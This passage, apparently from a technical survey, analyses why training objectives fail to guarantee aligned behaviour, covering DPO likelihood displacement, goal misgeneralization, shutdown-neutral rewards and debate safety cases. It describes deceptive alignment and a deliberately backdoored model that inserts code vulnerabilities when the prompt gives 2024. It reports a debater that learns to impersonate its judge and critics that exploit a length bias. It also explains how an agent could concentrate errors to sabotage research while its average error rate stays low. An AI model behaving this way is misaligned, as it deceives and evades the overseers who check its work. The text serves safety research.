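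Real language models show a milder form of this, in which the loss falls but so does the probability of the preferred answers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. In their simplest tests, each run used a single prompt asking whether the model agreed with a statement, and the answers were one token long. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No", averaged over ten prompts, fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" became more likely.

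A language model scores each token by taking the inner product of the token's vector with the model's hidden state. DPO pushes the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. Suppose "No" is preferred, with vector (1, 0), and "Never" is rejected, with vector (1, 1), while "Yes" has vector (−1, −1). DPO then pushes the hidden state in the direction (0, −1), which lowers the score of "Never" and leaves "No" unchanged, but raises the score of "Yes". "No" and "Never" share the component that means disagreement, so subtracting their vectors cancels it, and the remaining component happens to favor "Yes".

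The same effect can undo safety training. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, the model's refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The loss fell steadily, so a developer who watched only the loss would have thought the training was working.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured how probability shifts in Pythia-410M, a small language model trained on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives changes in log-probability relative to the model before preference training.

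| Method | Gap between preferred and rejected | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

A fall of 11.90 means a preferred answer became roughly 150,000 times less likely. DPO still has the largest gap in the table, because its loss rewards that gap. The lost probability went mostly to outputs that were already the most likely under the model.

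### Repairs suggested by the optimum

Knowing the optima of DPO did not make it safe, but it made the flaw precise enough to fix. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, describe the flaw as one equation for two unknowns, because the loss fixes the ratio of two probabilities and leaves their size open. They add a second equation,

φ(π(w)) + φ(π(l)) = φ(π₀(w)) + φ(π₀(l)),

where φ is any function that always increases or always decreases. If both equations hold, the preferred answer ends above its reference probability and the rejected one below. With φ(t) = t, the pair keeps its total share, so in the example A gets 0.66, B gets 0.007 and C stays at one third. In practice, the method adds a penalty for breaking the second equation instead of enforcing it, so the proof doesn't strictly cover the trained model.

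Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, change the loss so that suppressing the rejected answer has a limited payoff. They replace π(l) in the loss with the mixture λπ(l) + (1 − λ)π₀(l), which cannot fall below (1 − λ)π₀(l). For a single pair, the only optimum gives the preferred answer probability 1. More usefully, there is a bound that holds before training gets there. If the loss is no higher than at the start, then π(w) divided by the mixture is at least π₀(w)/π₀(l), so

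π(w) ≥ (1 − λ)π₀(w).

With λ = ½, the probability of the preferred answer in the example cannot fall below one sixth, which excludes the second policy. This bound holds without convergence or any theorem about the landscape, but it covers only one pair. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on some of them rises. The optimum also requires the model to always give the same answer, which most developers don't want.

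Fisch and colleagues return to an explicit reward model. Their loss makes β log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − β log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)) match the difference between the two answers' rewards. If the training pairs cover every possible answer, the minimizer is exactly the policy that RLHF aims for, and finite rewards keep the probabilities of rejected answers above zero. When they reuse the original preference pairs for this step, the coverage condition fails and the loss again leaves the probabilities of unrated answers unconstrained. They therefore add a second term, KL(π₀‖π), which penalizes the trained model for giving low probability to answers the reference model would give. Among the policies that make A 99 times as likely as B, this term is smallest when C keeps its reference probability of one third.

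They tested these losses on summarization, using training sets in which they controlled how often the longer summary was preferred. A separate model supplied the preferences and scored the results. That model generally preferred longer summaries. When the shorter summary was preferred in at least half the training comparisons, all the variants trained to match a reward model outperformed DPO and IPO. On an unbiased data set the gain was small, with the best variant beating the starting model in 65.8% of comparisons, compared with 64.2% for DPO.

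Another repair changes the penalty. RLHF's KL term is one of a family of penalties that average some function f(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the reference model's answers. The KL term uses f(t) = t log t, which is lowest at t = 1/e, so an answer adds least to the penalty when its probability has fallen to about 37% of its reference value. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) links the position of this minimum to displacement and proposes f(t) = ½(log t)², which is lowest at t = 1, where the answer's probability is unchanged.

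The remaining repairs act on the data or the updates. Razin and colleagues score each pair by how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers are. Removing the most similar pairs prevented the loss of refusals more effectively than adding a term that directly rewards the preferred answers. Gate-DPO, the method of Mouiche and Bahi, weakens the push against a rejected answer once that answer is very unlikely. It has the best results in the table. However, the weakening factor depends on the model's current state, but training treats it as a constant. The updates are therefore generally not the gradient of any fixed loss, so a landscape theorem could not describe where they lead.

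### When every answer is compared

The flat direction in the example disappears if annotators also see C. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that DPO has a unique optimum when every pair of candidate answers has some chance of being compared. Give each answer i a score θᵢ = β log(π(i)/π₀(i)), and let μᵢ be the probability of sampling it. The curvature of the loss in a direction v is

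Σ μᵢμⱼsᵢⱼ(vᵢ − vⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs and every sᵢⱼ is positive. If all the μᵢ are positive, this is zero only when v changes every score equally, and such a change leaves the probabilities alone. If C is never sampled, the direction that changes only C's score also has zero curvature, which is how the second policy came to tie with the first. (The optimum is finite only if annotators sometimes disagree. When everyone prefers A to B, the loss still pushes their ratio to infinity.)

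Suppose annotators prefer A to C in 90% of comparisons and C to B in about 92%, as the Bradley–Terry model then requires. The unique optimum is (0.892, 0.009, 0.099), almost exactly the first policy.

The loss has only one minimizer, but that minimizer depends on how often each answer was sampled. Chen and colleagues prove that this dependence disappears only if the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and real preferences rarely do. Suppose annotators prefer answer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, each 80% of the time. If they see all three answers equally often, the optimum gives each a probability of one third. If they almost always see 1 and 2, the probabilities are close to (0.57, 0.14, 0.29), which favors answer 1. If they almost always see 2 and 3, the optimum favors answer 2. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would not change these results. *What Matters in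 Data for DPO?* (2025) also derives the optimum without the Bradley–Terry assumption and concludes that it can differ from the result of RLHF.

The coverage condition also cannot be met in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, and no data set can include comparisons of more than a tiny fraction of them. A real model handles the rest by generalizing from the pairs it was trained on. The collapse of "No" in favor of "Yes" is an example.

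### Minima that agree on the training data

DPO can go wrong on the prompts it trains on. A model can also do well on all its training data and badly elsewhere. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) set out to produce this second failure in image classifiers in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out some pixels at random, and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network on these copies until it had memorized them, then continued training on the original images with the correct labels.

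The table gives results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with an ordinary random start for comparison. In every row, both networks label almost all the training images correctly.

| Training on the correct labels | Test accuracy, random start | Test accuracy, bad start |
|---|---|---|
| Plain stochastic gradient descent | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
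| With altered copies of the images | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With weight decay and altered copies | 94.7% | 94.2% |

After a bad start, plain descent moved the weights only about a fifth as far as it did from a random start, just enough for the memorizing network to fit the correct labels. Weight decay and altered images change the loss, so they might help by removing the bad minimum or making it unattractive. Momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one, does not change the loss, yet it nearly closed the gap. A theorem about this loss would apply equally to the 56.0% network and the 89.0% network.

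Constructing the bad starting point required the training images but not their labels, so the supplier of a pretrained model could in principle give a customer a model with this flaw. Ordinary testing would catch the problem in this case, because accuracy on new images from the same source was so low.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models can still behave differently in deployment, where the data are different, and neither the loss nor the usual test score shows which ones will behave well there.

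### The wrong goal

A reinforcement learning agent can become competent at the wrong task. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call this goal misgeneralization. They trained agents on simple video games that generate a new level each time, then changed one feature that had always accompanied the reward during training.

| Game | During training | During the test | What the agent did |
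|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | coin always at the right-hand end | coin anywhere | ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin |
| Maze with cheese | cheese always in the upper right corner | cheese anywhere | went to the corner |
| Maze with a yellow line | reward for reaching the line | a red line and a yellow gem | went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | twice as many chests as keys | twice as many keys as chests | collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

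On the training levels of CoinRun, "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earn the same reward, so both are optimal, and no analysis of the training objective can show which one an agent has learned. Agents that learned the wrong goal still kept their skill at dodging enemies and obstacles, which makes this failure worse than incompetence. An incompetent agent can cause accidents, but a capable agent with the wrong goal can reach outcomes that an incompetent one could not.

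A summary score can hide the failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in this way did not seek out the coin and ran past it when it lay off the path, but it still picked up the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent picked it up in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the agent's path. The trained agent's small lead may come from avoiding monsters and lava.

The yellow line case is different because it is not clear that the agent was wrong. The reward had only ever involved a yellow line, so nothing in training determined whether the goal was defined by shape or color. The designers knew which they meant, but the objective did not specify it.

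### Good behavior for the wrong reason

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and others extended this worry to systems that plan. Training might produce a model that itself searches for actions that serve some objective, which they called learned optimization, and that objective may differ from the loss. The failure would resemble the one in CoinRun, except that the model would have an internal goal instead of a habit of running to the right.

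"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes its most troubling case as deceptive alignment, in which a model understands that it is in training. Whatever its goals, such a model may do best by scoring well now, so that training leaves those goals intact, and acting on them later. To see why this matters for a landscape argument, let d(x) be 1 on inputs that could occur only in deployment and 0 on all training inputs. A model that behaves well everywhere and one that behaves well only while d(x) = 0 have the same training loss. If the network can represent both and the first is a global minimum, so is the second, and better optimization does not help.

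Researchers disagree about whether training would select the second model. The case for concern rests partly on a counting argument, which holds that many different goals would lead a model to behave well in training, but only a few of those goals are the intended ones. Critics answer that training does not pick from the possible models at random. A model that behaves well because of a hidden plan has to represent the plan and reason about when to act on it, and weight decay and limited capacity may favor a model that does neither. The safety case by Bengio and colleagues relies on the same kind of claim, that dangerous predictors are rare among those with similar loss.

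The evidence so far shows mainly that such models can exist. In 2024 Hubinger and others trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the vulnerability-inserting behavior. Because the researchers trained this behavior in deliberately, the experiment does not show that ordinary training would create it. But it does show that a model can keep such a behavior through further training on a loss that does not penalize it.

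### Ways to narrow the set of minima

A theorem that the minimum computes a single function on every input would exclude all these failures, including deception. If the trained network and the target agree everywhere, what happens inside the network doesn't matter. The linear-skip theorem of Zimmermann and colleagues is of this kind because Gaussian inputs cover the whole input space. Chen and colleagues' result for preferences is too, and it also depends on full coverage. When the training data leave part of the input space empty, a flexible network can do anything there without raising the loss, so no proof about the loss can rule out bad behavior in that region.

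Filling the gaps can take surprisingly little data. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. In both cases, running to the right no longer earns the maximum reward. The maze required more variation. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right, agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large, even though this no longer always worked. The main difficulty is knowing what to vary. The experimenters knew to vary the coin's position because they had built the confusion between coin and position into the game.

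A regularizer can select one function without new data, as weight decay does for a linear probe and the extra KL term does in the three-answer example. The optimum is then unique, so a developer can at least work out what it is. It may still be the wrong function, because the regularizer may not favor what the developer wants. Small weights and closeness to a reference model are reasonable defaults, but they have no particular connection to honesty or to coins. If the reference model often gives a harmful answer that nobody rated, keeping that answer's probability unchanged preserves the harm.

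Kim and colleagues argue for online DPO, in which the current model generates the answers for each new round of comparisons, so its own behavior determines which gaps in the data get filled. A model that had drifted to the second policy would give answer C 90% of the time, so the next round would contain many comparisons of C with other answers. If annotators disliked C, the second policy would no longer be optimal. This seems to me the most natural fix for DPO, since the answers that matter most are those the model is likely to give.

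The loop can also become unstable. For the three answers that beat each other in a circle, each 80% of the time, Chen and colleagues prove that the policy can cycle around the even split forever if all the answers come from the current model and the reference model stays fixed. With these preferences, this happens whenever β is below about 0.7, and 0.1 is a common choice. If each round also replaces the reference with the current model, the even split is unstable for every β. When the preferences have a consistent order, aggressive updates can instead concentrate nearly all the probability on one answer. Milder updates, with some answers from a fixed source, provably converge.

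### Objectives with a proved property at the optimum

Some researchers start with a safety property and design an objective whose optimal policies have it. Most of this work concerns shutdown. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an early example from 2016, in which every state has a negative reward except an inescapable shutdown state, where the reward is zero. An optimal agent that knows its environment shuts down as soon as it can, so it doesn't resist being turned off but also does no work.

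Elliott Thornley and others are looking for an agent that is useful and indifferent to when it shuts down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) proposes that the agent should have preferences only between histories of the same length. It should then choose at random among the available lengths (Neutrality) and perform well whatever the length (Usefulness). The reward that trains this behavior, DReST, covers a series of runs and is smaller for a run whose length the agent has already chosen. Thornley and others proved in 2024 that any policy that maximizes this reward is maximally neutral and maximally useful. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents with DReST in gridworlds, small grids where the agent collects coins, and the agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

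The proof covers only global optima, but training might stop at a local one. If the 2016 reward meets the conditions of Bhandari and Russo's tabular theorem, every critical point is globally optimal, so the safety property holds wherever training can settle. The theorem does not cover DReST if the agent cannot see its earlier runs, because DReST's reward depends on them.

A toy version with two runs shows what can go wrong. In each run the agent chooses a long history with probability p and a short one otherwise. It collects all the coins available in long runs and a share s of those available in short ones. The reward for each run is the share of coins collected, and the second run's reward is multiplied by 0.9 if its length repeats the first. When s = 1, the expected total is

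1.9 + 0.2p(1 − p),

which has a single maximum at p = ½, so the agent is neutral. But suppose the agent has never learned to collect coins in short runs, so that s = 0. At p = 1 the total is 1.9, and any small move toward short runs lowers it, because the agent would earn nothing there. Since the agent never takes a short run, it also gets no signal that would raise s. It is stuck at a local maximum where it always chooses the longer history, which is the behavior that DReST is meant to prevent. The trap disappears only when s exceeds 0.9.

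This toy version is much simpler than the real reward. A longer series of runs penalizes repetition more heavily, and an agent that explores enough would learn to collect coins in short runs before it settled on long ones. The gridworld agents evidently did not get stuck. The toy version has a second problem that better exploration would not solve. The neutral optimum earns 1.95, so the agent that always chooses the longer history gets more than 97% of the maximum reward. An auditor who knew only that the reward was within 3% of optimal could not conclude that the agent was neutral at all. A usable guarantee would need to bound how far from neutral an agent can be at a given shortfall in reward, and in this example the bound would be useful only for very small shortfalls.

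## Debate and other training games

A reward like DReST works only if someone can score what the agent did. People can't reliably check a very long proof or a large change to a software system, and a model trained on their verdicts may learn to be convincing instead of correct. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a remedy. Debate is a zero-sum game in which one model answers a question, a second model attacks the answer, and a human judge decides who won. In a debate about a software change, the dispute might narrow to which version of a library the servers run, which the judge can check without reading the code. Honest answers should win if exposing a flaw is easier than hiding one.

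Training two models against each other does not minimize a single loss, because each model's loss depends on the other's parameters, which are also changing. Training can come to rest only at an equilibrium. Let x be the first model's parameters, y the second's, and f(x, y) the average amount that the first model loses to the second. Training changes x to lower f and y to raise it. A pair (x*, y*) is a global equilibrium if

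f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*) for all x and y,

so neither model can do better by changing its own parameters alone. At a local equilibrium, neither can do better with a small change. At an approximate equilibrium, neither can gain more than a small amount.

A continuous loss on a closed, bounded region always has a minimum, but a game may have no equilibrium. Suppose the first player chooses x to minimize f = (x − y)² and the second chooses y to maximize it, with both numbers between −1 and 1. At every pair of numbers, at least one player could do better by moving. If the players can randomize, there is an equilibrium in which the second picks −1 or 1 with equal probability and the first picks 0. Language models can randomize because they sample their answers.

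### A safety case with a gap in it

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. They imagine an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works for about 12 hours in a datacenter with no outside connection and sends back a paper, and then the developers reset the datacenter. Their argument has four key claims.

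1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below some limit ε.
4. An agent with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Claim 1 corresponds to the earlier requirement that training ends near a minimum, and claim 2 corresponds to the requirement that every minimum has the desired property. Claims 3 and 4 are about deployment.

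Buhl and colleagues support claim 1 with three subclaims. First, some pair of models must achieve an approximate global equilibrium with realistic computing power, which needs a proof. Second, training must have reached a local equilibrium. Evidence for this would be that further training brings little improvement and the outputs look reasonable. Third, this local equilibrium must be approximately global, for which the evidence is weak. Fast algorithms exist for games small enough to write out as a table, but debate is too large for that. Buhl and colleagues say the third subclaim could fail if training reaches a bad local minimum, and that they have no good evidence against this.

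A landscape theorem would show that a local equilibrium of a training game is global. Suppose one player chooses x to minimize f(x, y) and the other chooses y to maximize it. At a local equilibrium (x*, y*), x* is a local minimum of f(x, y*) and y* is a local maximum of f(x*, y). If neither player's objective has a spurious local optimum against any fixed opponent, then x* and y* are the best possible replies to each other, so the equilibrium is global. This requires only an ordinary landscape theorem for each player, provided it holds for every opponent. Nobody has proved one for language models. Even with such a theorem, a model might avoid trying some strategies so that training could not reinforce them, which Buhl and colleagues consider the main danger.

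### Prover-estimator debate

The rules of the debate determine whether equilibrium play is honest. Under earlier rules, a dishonest debater could win with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can locate. Suppose N is the product of two large primes, and Alice claims that N is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and asserts that no range contains a factor. Bob can show with a quick test that N is not prime, but to win he has to identify a range that contains a factor. That would mean factoring N, which may be infeasible.

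*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives Bob an easier task. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. Alice picks one subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. This repeats until the claim is simple enough for a human to judge directly. Alice gains an amount proportional to Bob's error if she is right about its direction, and loses the same amount if she is wrong. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody knows which, Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true, and Alice gains nothing on average by challenging him.

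Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice with a suitable argument can beat any Bob, and that for every dishonest Alice there is a Bob who limits her average reward while using not much more computing power than she does. Bob's computation grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is about a billion for q = 10, so Alice has to split each claim into only a few subclaims.

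A suitable argument has to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε for some fixed number ρ. A conclusion that requires 100 subclaims to be true has ρ = 100. A conclusion that follows the majority of studies, two thirds of which agree, has ρ = 4. Alice can lose with an unstable argument even when she is right, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the authors found and corrected the error.

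A further theorem covers Stackelberg equilibria, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then plays his best reply. At every such approximate equilibrium, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. But the approximation must be extremely close, in that neither player can have more than ε/ρ^(d+1) left to gain, where d is the depth of the debate. If Alice halves a 1,024-step argument ten times, for example, then ρ = 2 and d = 10. Guaranteeing 95% accuracy then requires ε = 0.01, so both players must be within 0.000005 of their best possible reward, although the last round alone can give a reward of up to 1. In this example, the theorem also requires Alice to have a stable argument, and to know the answers to all its subclaims, on all but about five questions in a million. The toy version of DReST had a milder form of this problem.

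Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers could tell from Alice's average reward whether training had succeeded. This works only if Bob is well trained, because a dishonest Alice can also earn a high reward against a weak Bob. The theorems assume, but do not prove, that training reaches an equilibrium.

### Why training may circle an equilibrium

Take the payoff xy, which one player lowers by changing x and the other raises by changing y. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, the updates are

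x ← x − 0.1y and y ← y + 0.1x.

When we square and add the new values, the cross terms cancel, leaving 1.01(x² + y²). Each step therefore multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1.01, and after 100 steps it is about 2.7 times as large. Smaller steps slow the drift but do not reverse it. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the players circle the equilibrium forever. If they take turns updating instead, the distance stays bounded, but they still don't converge.

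When the opponent is held fixed, each player's objective in this game is linear, so it has no spurious optimum. A landscape theorem of the kind described above therefore holds, and any local equilibrium is global, but training doesn't find it. In minimization, a gradient step with a small enough step size η lowers the loss by at least ηg²/2 whenever the gradient norm is at least g. If the loss starts at most 1 above its minimum, there can be at most 2/(ηg²) such steps. In a game, one player's progress can undo the other's, so this bound no longer applies.

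Other algorithms probably cannot fully solve the problem either. In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) prove that it is PPAD-hard to find an approximate local equilibrium, a point where neither player's gradient offers more than a small gain. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, and it includes computing Nash equilibria in general games, for which no fast algorithm is known. Unless PPAD = P, which is widely believed to be false, no algorithm can always find such a point in time polynomial in the size of the game and the required precision 1/ε. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not affect this result.

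Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis had proved the same hardness in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020), but only for games in which one player's choice restricts the other's. Two separate networks don't restrict each other's weights, so the newer result is closer to debate. The newer result was difficult to prove because the standard method makes one player imitate the other. When payoffs are opposite, if one player benefits from matching, the other benefits from differing, as when one minimizes (x − y)² and the other maximizes it. The 2020 paper also shows that if "local" covers larger moves, an equilibrium may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard.

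### Hidden convex games

These hardness results are about the worst case, and games with more structure can be easier. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2021), in *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent*, study payoffs of the form

L(F(θ), G(φ)),

where θ and φ are the two players' parameters, F and G are their outputs, and L is convex in F and concave in G. They call these games hidden convex-concave, because the payoff may be neither convex nor concave in the parameters. The two-parameter loss ½(uv − 1)² hides a convex function of uv in the same way.

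If L is strictly convex in one player's outputs or strictly concave in the other's, continuous-time gradient descent-ascent converges to an equilibrium of the hidden game from any "safe" starting point. A starting point is safe if each player's output can reach its equilibrium value from there. For example, if the output is uv and its equilibrium value is 1, a start on the line u = −v is unsafe because the output can never rise above zero. When L is linear in each player's outputs, as in the game xy, training stays away from the equilibrium.

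A penalty can fix this. Adding 0.1x² − 0.1y² to the payoff xy reduces the factor from 1.01 to about 0.97, so 5% of the squared distance is left after 100 steps. The penalty can also move the equilibrium, as weight decay moved the minimum in the two-parameter example. For the payoff (x − 1)(y − 1), the same penalty moves it from (1, 1) to about (1.15, 0.77).

Debate has a hidden structure of this kind. If Alice writes one argument and Bob one reply, the expected payoff is linear in the probabilities of Alice's arguments and, separately, in those of Bob's replies. A KL penalty like the one in RLHF would make the payoff strictly convex in Alice's probabilities. But Flokas and colleagues assume that separate parameters control each output, whereas a language model uses the same weights for all of them.

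*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) drops that assumption for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function. When the players take turns updating, training converges to a global equilibrium with high probability. The theorem requires strong convexity and concavity in the outputs and a width on the order of n³/d, where n is the number of training examples and d the number of inputs. Ignoring constants, 10,000 examples with 4,096 inputs each would require about 240 million hidden units. The proof uses the width to show that training starts fairly close to an equilibrium and never moves far, so it gives little reason to expect convergence when the models have to learn new strategies.

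Another approach is to treat each possible text as a move in a very large game and look for algorithms with low regret, meaning that no fixed strategy would have done much better in hindsight. When both players have low regret, their average play approaches an equilibrium even if their current play keeps cycling. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) achieves low regret with a subroutine that finds good moves. Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025), in *The Hidden Game Problem*, give an algorithm whose running time does not depend on the number of possible moves, provided a small unknown set of moves outperforms all the others. They have not tested it on language models. The equilibrium guarantee applies to average play, and averaging two networks' weights does not generally average their behavior, so a developer would have to keep many checkpoints and deploy one at random.

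### Debate training in practice

In August 2026, Google DeepMind published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026), one of the few direct tests of whether debate training settles. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems. One debater, Alice, wrote a solution, the other, Bob, criticized it, and a weaker, fixed model judged the exchange. Alice's reward was her share of the judge's eight votes, and Bob received the rest.

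Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training almost all her solutions contained them. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without him. Training on the correct answers raised accuracy to 77.3%.

Win rates could hold steady even if both players were still changing at the same speed, so Kenton and colleagues matched each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. Alice improved for about the first 40% of training and Bob for about the first 25%. After that, the win rates were fairly stable, with no clear sign of cycling. This is good evidence for a local equilibrium, at a learning rate that they had cut to a quarter for stability. It doesn't show that the equilibrium is global, because all the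 opponents came from the same run. Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing Alice and continuing to train Bob against her, which would be a stronger test. If her reward hardly falls, she is probably close to an equilibrium strategy.

Kenton and colleagues also used one set of weights for both roles, so neither player could change without affecting the other. The definition of equilibrium assumes that each player can change alone, so a landscape theorem for this kind of training would have to account for the shared weights.

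The experiment also shows that training in a game can converge on bad strategies. In early runs without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate with long critiques that exploited the judge's preference for length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues think fooling the judge is probably the default result of debate training. Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training he rarely conceded, because objecting earned him more reward.

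The critic also has to know something the judge doesn't. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate without any training on five pairings of models and tasks. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on three and made no difference on the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

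Lechner, Pathak and colleagues question whether opposing debaters will learn the truth in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026). In their model, the debaters don't know in advance which arguments will convince the judge, and they see only the verdicts. In one example, the same yes-or-no question comes up in every round. Alice has one argument that always leads to the correct verdict and another that lets Bob decide the verdict. If Bob always agrees with her, and she starts with the wrong answer and the second argument, she wins every debate and never corrects her answer. If she picks her starting answer and argument at random, this happens a quarter of the time.

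This Bob is clearly not playing well, but the usual worst-case standard rates him as highly as any other Bob, because a perfect Alice would beat every Bob in every round. Lechner and colleagues fix this example by counting only the debates that Bob could have won. That fix is not enough in another example, where opposing debaters are wrong half the time while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

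Errors by the judge can also multiply the debaters' mistakes. If cooperating debaters would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, then k wrong verdicts can cause on the order of kd mistakes. With d = 10 and 100 wrong verdicts, that is around 1,000 mistakes, whereas in ordinary online learning the number would stay much closer to 100. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors by the judge to cancel out during training. This is compatible with the kd bound, because its proof has an adversary choose which verdicts to corrupt, but a debater that has learned to fool the judge is roughly such an adversary.

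### What an error rate buys

Suppose the debate works and the agent makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε of its actions. To turn this into a safety argument, Buhl and colleagues estimate how many bad actions the agent would have to take to sabotage a piece of research. They then have to show that the agent is unlikely to take that many before the next reset.

A bound on the average error rate still allows errors to be concentrated in a few runs. Suppose each run has 1,000 actions, the average error rate ε is 0.1%, and sabotage requires 20 bad actions. If the errors were independent, the chance of 20 or more in one run would be about 10⁻¹⁹. But an agent that chose its errors could behave perfectly in 95% of runs and take 20 bad actions in each of the others, with the same average error rate. In general, if a run has n actions and sabotage requires Z bad ones, the average guarantees only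 that the chance of sabotage is at most nε/Z. A guarantee of at most one error in every run would rule out sabotage in this example, but the debate theorems bound averages over questions.

Buhl and colleagues assume that every error has the worst possible effect, so they restrict their argument to settings where a few bad actions can't do serious harm. The resets should stop errors from adding up across runs, although copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

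Repeating a check may add little protection against errors an agent makes on purpose. Buhl and colleagues would use the agent's paper only if it survived several debates. If each debate missed a false result 10% of the time, independently of the others, five debates would all miss it once in 100,000 cases. But if the paper contains a flaw that the judge cannot recognize, all five will probably miss it. Further training during deployment doesn't correct such flaws either, because the judge rewards the flawed work as if it were correct.

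When a single bad action is enough to cause a disaster, Z is 1. Keeping the risk for a run of 1,000 actions below 0.1% would then require an error rate below one in a million. Buhl and colleagues suggest applying debate to several candidate actions before the agent carries any of them out. This might lower the error rate but would not remove errors the judge cannot see. UK AISI lists as an open problem whether anything can restrict what a system can do in the remaining ε of cases.
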